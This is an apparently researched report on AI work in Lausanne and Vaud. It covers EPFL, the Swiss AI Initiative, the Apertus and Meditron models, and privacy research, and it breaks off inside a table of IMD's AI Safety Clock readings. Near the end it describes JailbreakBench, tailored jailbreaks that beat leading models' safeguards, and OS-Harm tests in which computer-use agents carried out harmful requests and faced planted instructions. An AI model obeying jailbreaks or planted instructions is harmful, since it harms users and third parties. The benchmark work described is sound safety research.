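# AI in Lausanne and the Canton of Vaud: EPFL, Apertus and the Swiss AI Initiative

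## EPFL, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Canton of Vaud

Lausanne, the capital of the French-speaking Swiss canton of Vaud, is home to EPFL (École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne), one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. EPFL and the other institute, ETH Zurich, lead the Swiss AI Initiative, a publicly funded research programme whose best-known product is Apertus, a family of large language models. A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which enables it to write and answer questions. It stores what it learns as numbers called weights. The two Apertus models have about 8 billion and 70 billion weights, hence the names 8B and 70B.

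Some companies, including Meta and Alibaba, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but keep some or all of the training data and code private. Apertus is fully open, meaning that its developers also publish the data, code and training recipe, so outsiders can inspect the work and in principle repeat it. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the technical report on the first version, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) name two faults in existing open models that they set out to fix: little regard for the rights of people who own the training text, and limited coverage of most of the world's languages.

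Training such a model takes a lot of computation, especially in pretraining, the first stage, when the model processes trillions of tokens. Researchers measure this computation in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour of calculation by one graphics processor. Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer that the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) runs in Lugano.

### Who governs what

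EPFL is in the Canton of Vaud but answers to the ETH Board, not the cantonal government. The Board governs the ETH Domain, a federal group made up of EPFL, ETH Zurich and four research institutes. It appoints the professors and the members of EPFL's executive board. In May 2026, it appointed professors at the request of the two presidents, Joël Mesot for ETH Zurich and Anna Fontcuberta i Morral for EPFL, according to the ETH Board's *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026).

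The federal government pays for most of this, and funding is short. The ETH Board expects the domain's reserves to fall to about CHF 300 million by the end of the 2025–2028 funding period, CHF 1.2 billion less than at the end of 2019. It does not expect spending those reserves to make up for the missing federal funds. The domain's institutions have already suspended some research investments, including in digitalisation, and EPFL has capped its admissions.

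The canton runs its own administration and makes the rules for it, including those on data protection. According to a Canton de Vaud report, the federal data protection act covers the federal administration and the private sector, while Vaud's own law, from 2007, covers the cantonal and communal administrations and bodies that carry out public tasks for them. Federal and cantonal roles are less separate in funding. Switzerland Innovation's *SDSC boosts AI innovation from new HQ at Biopôle* reports that the canton has committed CHF 7.5 million through 2028 to the Swiss Data Science Center, a joint venture of EPFL and ETH Zurich that has chosen Lausanne for its national headquarters.

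### The EPFL AI Center

EPFL coordinates its work on AI through the EPFL AI Center. GGBA's *EPFL's new AI Center to pioneer AI research and collaboration in Switzerland* (2023) reported the launch on 5 December 2023. EPFL tied the center to the Bletchley Declaration, in which Switzerland and many other countries had just agreed to work on identifying the shared risks of AI. It named two professors as co-directors: Pascal Frossard, an electrical engineer who works on interpretable machine learning, and Marcel Salathé, a digital epidemiologist. It is less certain who runs the center day to day, because the EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* lists Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche as executive director, but EPFL advertised that post in January 2026 in a notice titled *Executive Director*.

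EPFL AI Center's *Research initiatives* lists seven strands of research: health, science, robotics, education, sustainability, the fundamentals of AI, and AI for society. AI for society covers safety, ethics and the balance between transparency and privacy, and the center wants to build it into the other six strands rather than treat it as a separate field. The center also hosts the Lausanne unit of ELLIS, a European network for machine learning research. The center's postdoctoral fellows work across several laboratories, and the Swiss AI Initiative partly funds them, according to EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI in Research*.

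In November 2025 the center and the University of Geneva held an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who spent four days over two weekends hearing experts, choosing issues and drafting proposals. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses and that 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 said they could attend all four days. The organisers then picked 40 of them in a weighted random draw, and the resulting group was reasonably close to the region's population in age, sex, education and political leaning.

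In the questionnaire, 57% of respondents expressed high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. Seven in ten wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. However, only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put some people off. The results therefore reflect the views of residents already interested in AI better than those of the region as a whole.

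The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, and lasting public funding for AI research, for which it gave EPFL, ETH Zurich and Apertus as examples. The funding request deserves some caution because it favours the organiser. The EPFL AI Center paid for the event jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and Salathé gave the introductory lecture, which touched on open models and Swiss initiatives. Participants rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11, but that does not show what the same 40 people would have proposed after hearing, say, a critic of public spending on language models. The proposals are not binding, and the center offers them as material for political and academic debate.

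The EPFL AI Center runs the *Geneva AI Initiative* with the Swiss Data Science Center for non-governmental and international organisations based in Geneva. Up to 25 organisations can each send someone to a free four-day course. An expert then helps each participant turn a problem at work into a project proposal, and a committee selects projects to fund for up to a year. Applicants need no technical background, but a funded project must have a partner with one.

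### The Swiss AI Initiative

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023, the same month the EPFL center opened. The launch statement, EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, promised new language models whose training anyone could understand, and ten million GPU hours on Alps over the following 12 months, equivalent to more than 1,100 years on a single GPU.

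The reasoning behind the programme is partly political. In its *Call for Large Grants*, which sets the rules for its 2025 grants, the Swiss AI Initiative argues that a few private companies control a key technology, and that this endangers transparency, intellectual property, personal data and the fit between AI systems and the values of the societies that use them. It therefore aims to build the capacity to train large models inside public institutions, give the results away, and advise policymakers on regulation.

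The Swiss AI Initiative is a research programme operated by the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), a joint institute of ETH Zurich and EPFL. The institute is newer than the programme. The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024) dates its announcement to 3 October 2024. According to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme can draw on more than 800 researchers at over ten Swiss academic institutions.

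Most of the support comes as computing time. CSCS contributed the first ten million GPU hours. The main cash funding is CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, or about CHF 5 million a year across all projects. The ETH Board granted it when the institute was founded, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The telecommunications company Swisscom joined the institute as a strategic partner in May 2025. Its announcement (Swisscom, 2025) mentions knowledge transfer and Swiss sovereignty in AI but does not give an amount.

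A steering committee sets the initiative's strategy and allocates its resources. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* page lists six voting members, three from each university, so neither side can outvote the other. CSCS, which runs the supercomputer, is a non-voting observer.

Researchers outside the core programme get access through open calls, whose rules have changed over time. In 2025 the initiative had 10 to 20 million GPU hours and about CHF 2 million for staff. One project could receive up to CHF 1 million of that money if the applicants found matching funds worth 50%. At least one scientific lead had to come from the ETH Domain. The fourth call, which closed in September 2026, opened the lead role to any Swiss public research institution, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Funding for staff and research is now an exception, and EPFL gives the ceiling as CHF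 200,000 per project. Outside experts judge the science, the team, the expected impact and whether the project can be done in a year. Two reviewers from CSCS then check that the code can run efficiently on Alps and that the applicants have justified the hours they requested. AI safety is one of the call's nine topics. Smaller projects can apply at any time and run for six months.

### Alps and the computing behind Apertus

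ETH Zurich inaugurated the Alps supercomputer on 14 September 2024. It has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to ETH Zurich's *'Alps' supercomputer inaugurated* (2024), and ranks among the world's ten most powerful. Apertus is the largest job it has run so far.

How large can be worked out from three numbers in the technical report. The 70B model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At full scale the team used 4,096 GPUs, and each GPU processed 723 tokens per second. Together they got through

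723 × 4,096 ≈ 2.96 million tokens per second,

and the whole training text therefore takes

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 2,960,000 ≈ 5.07 million seconds,

or about 59 days. Multiplying the running time by 4,096 GPUs gives 5.8 million GPU hours. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report around 6 million for the main run, so the estimate holds up well. The 8B model was much cheaper. It ran at about 6,960 tokens per second per GPU, which works out at roughly 600,000 GPU hours for the same amount of text.

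Training would take 59 days only if nothing went wrong. The team estimates that a realistic run on 4,096 GPUs would take about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU hours, with the extra time going to overheads. With this many processors working in step, something fails every few hours, and one failed node can stop the entire job. The team therefore saved a copy of the model's state every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at 16.8 million tokens per step. A crash loses the work done since the last copy, plus the time needed to restart and reload. The first attempt also suffered from slow file storage, a fault in the GPU driver, and a bug in the Linux kernel that crashed nodes. The team would expect a run to take 90 days now that those problems are solved. The actual run took several months on between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs, and the reported 6 million GPU hours exclude failures and downtime.

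The team estimates that the computation used 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, again assuming 90 days. CSCS runs on hydropower and cools its machines with water from Lake Lugano, which it returns to the lake.

Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* reports that Apertus uses a significant share of the available public computing resources, and that Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges debate about the allocation. The article names no critics and gives no percentage, but published figures allow a rough estimate. Apertus's six million GPU hours equal between 30% and 60% of everything the initiative planned to hand out through its 2025 calls. They equal about 6% of the roughly 94 million GPU hours that Alps could deliver in a year if every chip ran around the clock. Machine learning groups that compete for the initiative's grants therefore have more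 reason to object than climate scientists who use Alps.

Two of the steering committee's six voting members, Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL, are among the three leaders of Apertus. Two more, Ana Klimovic and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, are listed as advisers in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the current version. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small country, since the people who know how to train a large model are the obvious choices for the committee. Outside reviewers also assess the grant proposals. Still, the 2025 call rules contain no provision on conflicts of interest, and one would be useful when a single project is this dominant.

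Demand is unlikely to fall. Apertus 1.5 continued the first version's pretraining with another 2 trillion tokens for the 70B model and 4 trillion for the 8B model. The developers plan to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

The amount of computing used in training also affects how a model is regulated. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for the first 70B model, about two thirds of the threshold. That is roughly 450 billion operations per token, so the 2 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 bring the total to around 7.6 × 10²⁴. This rough estimate ignores the later training stages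 and the new version's longer inputs. At the same rate, a model of this size would reach the threshold at about 22 trillion tokens, and Apertus has now been trained on 17 trillion. Version 2.0 could exceed it if the model is much larger or trains for much longer. The developers also describe Apertus as compliant, but this refers to the Act's separate provisions on training data.

### The canton's digital policy

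Vaud approaches AI as an employer and a user of software. The cantonal government, the Conseil d'État, sets the overall direction in its programme for 2022 to 2027. Two measures in the programme directly concern computing. One is to speed up the administration's move to digital services, and the other concerns the canton's digital sovereignty, broadly its control over its own data and systems. The canton's master plan for information systems for 2023–2028 includes both. The federal universities also used the phrase "digital sovereignty" when they launched the Swiss AI Initiative, but they were referring to the ability to train models, while the cantonal plan deals with the information systems of a public administration.

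The office in charge is the Direction générale du numérique et des systèmes d'information (DGNSI), in Renens, next to Lausanne. It is responsible for the canton's IT security policy, *Politique générale de sécurité des systèmes d'information* (2022), and has a digital unit that works on rules and good practice for AI.

Those rules grew out of a working group from several departments, which met from December 2023 to August 2024. The department for culture, infrastructure and human resources commissioned the group, and the canton's delegate for digital affairs led it. The Canton de Vaud (2024) published the results as *L'intelligence artificielle dans le Canton de Vaud*. According to a committee report to the cantonal parliament, also from the Canton de Vaud, the canton then produced a first set of guidelines for staff, which are in line with the federal government's principles and available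 on the canton's intranet. Online training was to follow. An older and more general text, Canton de Vaud's *Directive LPers n° 50.1* (2004), also applies. It sets out employees' rights and duties when they use the canton's computers, internet access and email. The government last amended it in March 2024.

The Canton de Vaud (2024) sets a stricter rule for schools. In its AI guide for teachers, it accepts AI in schoolwork only where the teacher has authorised and supervises its use. It also warns that AI tools produce statistical answers without any analysis, and that these answers are not always reliable.

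Vaud's communes run their own offices and face decisions similar to the canton's, with far fewer staff. The association of Vaud communes (UCV) has a separate guide to generative AI for them, *Intelligence artificielle et communes vaudoises*. It starts from the questions local officials were already asking about tools such as ChatGPT, including how AI would change their jobs.

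## How Apertus performs, and the Meditron medical models

Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026. It follows instructions well and handles some languages that other developers neglect, but it is far behind the best models of its size in mathematics and programming. EPFL researchers have also built medical models on Apertus as part of the Meditron family, which began in 2023.

### Benchmark scores

Xu and colleagues compare Apertus 1.5 with a dozen other models. The table shows some of their results for two of these models, OLMo and Qwen. OLMo, from the American institute AI2, is fully open like Apertus, while Alibaba's Qwen is open-weight. All scores are percentages, and the models answered without first writing out their reasoning.

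| Benchmark | Subject | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | obeying explicit instructions | 87.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | knowledge of Switzerland | 64.6 | 53.4 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.3 |
| Global-MMLU | academic subjects in many languages | 59.4 | 46.4 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
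| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 51.2 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 89.6 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 68.8 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 96.2 |

The first 70B Apertus model was weak at following instructions, scoring only 65.1 on IFEval. The new 8B model beats every model in its class on that test, including the open-weight ones. In mathematics and code, Apertus scores below even OLMo. OLMo is also fully open, so full openness cannot fully explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that around 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English.

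Apertus 1.5 can also reason in writing before it answers, which raises the 8B model's score on MATH-500 from 51.2 to 71.4. On the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, it scores 23.8 with reasoning, compared with 69.1 for the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B.

Xu and colleagues write that Apertus is strongest, relative to its peers, in languages. They report that the 8B model trails Qwen by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only 2 or 3 on multilingual and cultural ones. The median gap across the twelve benchmarks they list is that small, but the average is about 6 points because Qwen is far ahead on a few, including a multilingual logic test where it leads by 27. Among the larger models, the fully open K2-V2 beats Apertus on Global-MMLU and SwitzerlandQA.

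The clearest lead is in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. When translating from German into standard written Romansh, the 8B model scores 65.7 on ChrF, which measures how closely the characters match a human translation. Google's Gemma 4, almost four times as large, scores 49.3. Translation into some other languages got worse between versions. English to Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and English to Serbian in Cyrillic fell from 54.9 to 8.2, most likely because the model now writes Serbian in Latin letters, which ChrF counts as almost entirely wrong.

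There is less evidence on agent tasks, in which a model carries out several steps with outside software. The 70B model scores 56.0 on a test of calling software functions correctly, but Xu and colleagues give no scores for competing models. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that it is not yet at the level of other open-weight models on agent tasks, though he otherwise recommends it.

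### Tests by outsiders

The most detailed outside test comes from Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency that runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot for questions about the city. The chatbot searches the city's website for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Liip runs the main version on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a second version on Apertus 1.5 70B. On 7 August 2026, one person put the same 20 questions to both, and Liip's software graded the answers from 1 to 6. Luna averaged 5.15 and Apertus 4.70. Luna did better on six questions, Apertus did better on two, and they tied on the rest.

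Apertus did worse on what Liip calls faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved documents support the answer. Over several weeks of ordinary use, it scored 0.56 (287 answers), against 0.84 for Luna (216 answers). These scores are for whole systems, which differ in more than the language model. Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token, so Liip gives it only 16,000 tokens of retrieved text per question and gives Luna 32,000. The two systems also use different search models. When someone asked for Zurich's population, the search model used with Apertus ranked statistics from 2010 to 2013 above the current page, and those long documents filled the available space. Liip could separate the effect of the language model from these other differences by running Luna on the same 16,000 tokens from the same search.

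Apertus 1.5 also refuses to answer more often than version 1.0. When asked for the mayor's name, version 1.0 gave an outdated one and scored 3, while version 1.5 answered that the documents did not contain the name and scored 2. Such refusals helped lower the share of acceptable answers from 100% to 85%, although a refusal is arguably better for a resident than a wrong name.

Apertus also reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems, according to the Swissinfo article *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025). The article dates from December 2025, so it concerns version 1.0. Xu and colleagues report results for the new version on BBQ, a standard test of social bias where higher is better. Preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from scored answers, raised the 70B model's score from 68.1 to 80.5 but left the 8B model at about 68.

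### Adoption and the two-year gap

Federico Magnolfi, also of Artificialy, estimates that the first version of Apertus was roughly two years behind the leading American models of its time. Oleg Lavrovsky of the Apertus team replies that it was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for companies and researchers to adapt. That describes the aim fairly, but a product built on a weaker model still starts with a handicap, which matters little for translation and a great deal for programming. The next chance to catch up is version 2.0, planned for 2027.

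By September 2026, Apertus had more than four million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. This count is a poor measure of use because one download may be a brief experiment or an automated system fetching the same files again, and it excludes people who use Apertus through a hosted service. Lavrovsky also reports at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derived models, which are more informative figures. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for one version of SEA-LION, its project for Southeast Asian languages, because it wanted to know exactly what data had gone into the model.

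The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of administrative documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages. According to Russo's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, Apertus 8B scored 90% on the developer's own benchmark before further training on the task and 94% afterwards. Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4%, apparently without such training, so comparing it with the 94% score favours Apertus. The canton also chose Apertus because the tool runs in the canton's own data centre and confidential documents never leave it. Russo reports that about 100 employees were to test the tool first.

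### How EPFL made the first Meditron

Meditron began in 2023, before Apertus. Two of its senior researchers, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, now help lead Apertus. Mary-Anne Hartley, a physician who directs EPFL's LiGHT laboratory, has guided the later versions of Meditron. According to the ETH Board's *Where AI makes a real difference*, she hopes that in the long term a chatbot will give people in Africa medical help in their own language.

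Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023), in *MEDITRON-70B*, started from the 7- and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 2 because training a large model from scratch would have cost too much. They first collected 46.7 billion tokens of training text, including 40.7 billion from full medical papers in the PubMed database and 5.5 billion from abstracts. They removed author lists, bibliographies, tables and figures. They also replaced each citation mark with the cited paper's title, hoping the model would learn to cite accurately.

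They also gathered 46,469 clinical guidelines from 16 sources, including the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. Guidelines turn the evidence into advice on patient care that takes local resources into account, so they come closest to what a clinician needs. But they are short, and made up only 0.2% of the tokens. A model trained only on medicine tends to forget other things it has learned, so the training data also included general text from the web and elsewhere, about 1% of the total.

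The team then continued Llama 2's pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, on the medical text. The 70B model trained on 128 GPUs at 40,200 tokens per second, so one pass through the text would take about 13 days, or 41,000 GPU hours. That is less than 1% of what Apertus 70B needed, although Meditron's chips were older. Finally, the researchers trained separate copies of the model on the practice questions for individual medical exams.

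The 70B model scored 70.2% on MedQA, a set of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and came within 5% of GPT-4. Hernández Cano and colleagues still advised against using the model in medicine without further adaptation and testing, including randomised trials in real practice.

Later versions used different base models and added conversational training. Meditron-3 builds on Llama 3.1, and Boisson extended the recipe to the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families in a master's thesis. Releases became less open for a time. The first Meditron came with its training code and the guidelines the team had permission to share, but Meditron-3 came with only its weights.

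### MeditronFO and the price of openness

EPFL presented MeditronFO ("fully open") in June 2026. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin et al., 2026) describes it as the first family of medical models whose base models and medical training are both fully open. The researchers applied the same training recipe to five fully open base models: Apertus 70B and 8B, OLMo 2 32B, and two sizes of the European EuroLLM.

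This recipe skips continued pretraining and trains finished chat models on about 600,000 example questions and answers. These total about 150 million tokens, roughly 1/300 of the text used to train the first Meditron. About a third of the examples come from eight public datasets. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated the rest: new exam questions, questions based on the clinical guidelines, and open-ended patient cases. Where the right answer was known, the model tried up to eight times to match it. The researchers also removed examples that overlapped with the tests.

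On five medical benchmarks, the resulting Apertus 70B model averages 53.8%, up from 47.2% for plain Apertus. MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, averages 60.7% with fewer than half as many weights. As a control, the researchers also trained Gemma 3 27B, the general model underneath MedGemma, on their own open data, and it averaged 58.6%. About 2 points of MedGemma's 6.9-point lead therefore come from Google's undisclosed medical training, and about 5 come from starting with Gemma instead of Apertus. The team used the first version of Apertus, so a MeditronFO based on Apertus 1.5 might do better.

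The gains on the smaller models probably look larger than they are. Apertus 8B improved by 12.8 points on average, but 7.6 of those came from one benchmark, PubMedQA, where its score doubled from 37.6 to 75.6. That test accepts only yes, no or maybe, and plain Apertus 8B scored close to what guessing would achieve. Much of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form.

The openness has two limits. OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-OSS-120B, so nobody can trace the origin of the examples it generated, roughly 64% of the total. EPFL says clinicians contributed throughout the process, but four physicians checked only three question-and-answer pairs for each prompt template. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge that this can catch systematic errors but not errors in individual examples.

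### Why exam scores are not enough

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and usually offers a short list of options, while a clinician's question often leaves out something important, and a good reply may be to ask for it. The right treatment also depends on what the hospital has available. Exam datasets also cover some areas of medicine poorly. Of the public questions that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues collected, only 15% concerned emergency care and under 9% concerned a life-threatening condition.

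Their experiments also suggest that doing well on exams and giving good open-ended answers require different training. When they removed the guideline questions from the training data, the benchmark average rose from 53.8% to 54.3%. Removing the open-ended patient cases barely changed that average, but the model then won fewer direct comparisons on clinical questions.

Hartley introduced a different kind of test, MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation). On this platform, clinicians write questions from their own field and see two answers without knowing which model wrote which. They pick the better one, then grade the answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 of these comparisons, made by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

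They found that the answer clinicians prefer is often not the safer one. GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred of the 12 models, yet it also had the highest share of failing grades for harmlessness, 18.0%. Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.06, so the two are almost unrelated. The paper's chart gives −0.61, which those scores do not reproduce. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did.

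GPT-OSS-120B wrote most of the MeditronFO training examples. In the MOOVE data, clinicians preferred a Meditron based on Llama 3.3 to plain Llama 3.3, but they gave the Meditron failing grades for harmlessness more often (14.8% against 6.8%). The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't prove that one model is more dangerous than another, but they are a good reason to compare the models on the same questions.

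MeditronFO's developers relied partly on an automated version of MOOVE, in which a language model replaces the clinicians as judge. This judge preferred their version of Gemma to MedGemma in 58.6% of comparisons. But they found it less discerning than clinicians about harm, and one of their own examples shows that it can also reward details it has no means of checking. In that example, a radiologist at CHUV, Lausanne's university hospital, asks how to scan an injured cyclist. The judge chose the MeditronFO answer partly for its details of CHUV's scanners, although the question contained no information about them.

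### Hospital studies

CHUV has run its own MOOVE project. According to CHUV, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 patient cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations, which the hospital used to adapt Meditron-3. It reports improvement on all 11 dimensions it measured, including safety, and results comparable to leading commercial models. Some improvement was to be expected, since CHUV trained the model on its clinicians' preferences and then had clinicians assess it. *Keeping humans in the loop* (Carra, 2026) gives somewhat lower counts for what appears to be the same study and marks it as under review. Carra's reasons for an in-house model include patient privacy and independence from suppliers.

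Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at intensive care in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*. Eight intensive care specialists from a Swiss university hospital wrote 200 questions. Meditron-3 answered each one twice, and the specialists chose the better answer and graded it from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged 4.10 for communication and clarity, but only 3.33 for agreement with guidelines and 3.06 for relevance and completeness. The typical answer is probably worse, because the specialists graded only the better of each pair. They also agreed only moderately on which answer was better. The study did not compare Meditron-3 with another model or a human doctor, and in August 2026 it was still awaiting peer review.

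None of these studies followed patients. The nearest thing to a field test is MAM\*AI, a project to bring Meditron to midwives and other maternity staff in Zanzibar. Swissinfo names the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute and the non-profit D-tree as partners. The extent of the rollout is unclear, and no randomised trial of Meditron appears to have reported results.

A trial of a different assistant in Kenya gives an idea of what such a trial would involve. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* covers 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the assistant, but chance could explain the difference. A benefit is hard to detect when failures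 are this rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need roughly 10,800 patients in each group, and more if it had to account for differences between clinicians.

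## Research on robustness, privacy and AI risk in Lausanne

EPFL researchers also test AI systems and privacy tools built by others. Nicolas Flammarion's group and its collaborators study robustness, meaning whether a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail. EPFL's SPRING lab works on privacy. The Lausanne business school IMD publishes the AI Safety Clock, its estimate of how close the world is to losing control of AI.

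### Measuring whether safeguards hold

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer one anyway. Claims about how well models resist jailbreaks were once hard to compare because each research group used its own list of requests and its own definition of success. Image recognition had the same problem earlier, and Flammarion helped create RobustBench, which ranks image models by how well they withstand a common set of attacks. JailbreakBench, published in 2024 by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues including Flammarion, does much the same for language models.

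The test uses a fixed list of 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and disinformation. Researchers with a new attack run it on all 100 requests, with the target model on standard settings. A second language model, the judge, assesses whether each answer fulfils the request. The attack success rate is the percentage of these requests that the judge marks as fulfilled. The test also includes 100 harmless requests on similar subjects, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score but be useless.

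The judge is the weak point of any such test, so Chao and colleagues compared several candidates' verdicts with human labels. They chose Meta's Llama 3 70B, which agreed with the human majority about nine times in ten. Its weights are public, so anyone can run the same judge years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a commercial model.

A list of 100 requests is also fairly short. If the list is treated as a sample of everything people might ask, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. A low rate shows only that the attacks tried so far have mostly failed. In separate work from 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that attacks tailored to a particular model could defeat the safeguards of all the leading models they tested.

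An AI agent that operates a computer can do harm directly, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues (2025), again including Flammarion, built OS-Harm to test such agents. It consists of 150 tasks on a simulated desktop with programs such as an email client, a browser and a code editor. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In others, the request is innocent, but the agent comes across instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. The remaining tasks involve no attacker and test whether the agent does damage through its own mistakes.

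A judge model labels whether the agent completed the task and whether it acted safely. Compared with human labels, the judge reached an F1 score of 0.76 for completion and 0.79 for safety. F1 combines the share of real cases that the judge identifies with the share of its positive labels that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The judge is accurate enough to detect large differences between agents, but it makes too many errors to certify an agent as safe.

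The agents, which ran on models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out many of the openly harmful requests and had some trouble with the other two kinds of task. Those models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents behave, but the test design is still useful. Maksym Andriushchenko, a senior member of the OS-Harm team, has since left EPFL to lead a research group in Tübingen.

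### Why synthetic data does not reliably anonymise people

Hospitals and statistical offices often want to share records that contain private information. One popular solution is synthetic data, where a model learns the patterns in the real records and generates artificial ones for the owner to publish instead. No row belongs to a real person, so the data looks anonymous.

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tested this idea at the SPRING lab in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022). They picked a target person and generated synthetic data from a set of real records that either included that person or did not. An attacker who already knew the target's details saw the synthetic data, but not the real records, and had to guess whether the target was in the set. Being in the set can itself be sensitive, for example if the set contains only patients with a certain disease.

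An attacker who guesses is right half the time, while one who has the original records can look the person up and always be right. Doubling the attacker's accuracy and subtracting 1 gives their advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. If synthetic data lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%, the advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so publishing it instead of the original records removes only half of the risk.

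The researchers found that synthetic data protected many people well but hardly protected some, especially those with unusual records. They could not predict who would be exposed, because that depended on which patterns the generator happened to preserve. An average privacy score can completely hide this uneven protection. The generator can protect unusual people by removing what makes their records unusual, but then the data is of little use to someone studying a rare disease. Synthetic data offered no better compromise between privacy and usefulness than older methods of anonymisation.

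Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect the output, does give a guarantee, but it reduces accuracy. The team also found that existing software broke the guarantee by taking details such as the range of values directly from the real data. Carmela Troncoso, who led the lab at the time, has since moved to the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany. EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) connects the university's laboratories with outside partners, including Swisscom and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

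### IMD's AI Safety Clock

At EPFL, students interested in AI risk have their own association, Safe AI Lausanne. IMD launched a clock for a wider public in September 2024 (IMD, 2024). It is modelled on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to warn of nuclear war and other catastrophes. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do humanity significant harm. IMD uses this term for a highly capable system that acts outside human control and can affect the physical world. The scale starts at 11 pm, and the first reading was 29 minutes to midnight, about halfway.

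Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, directs the IMD centre that runs the clock. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page lists three factors: sophistication (how well AI reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without people) and execution (what it can do in the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). The team also considers regulation and the safety policies of AI companies, which can hold the clock back.

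The table shows every reading up to March 2026, based on the history in IMD (2025) and the latest announcement in IMD (2026). The monthly rates are calculated from the dates.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Minutes moved per month | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – | Rapid progress in language models, early agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | 1.0 | Open-source models, new agents, AI companies' defence work |
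| February 2025 | 24 | 0.9 | Cheap open models such as DeepSeek, more agents, heavy investment, US deregulation, companies putting products before safety |
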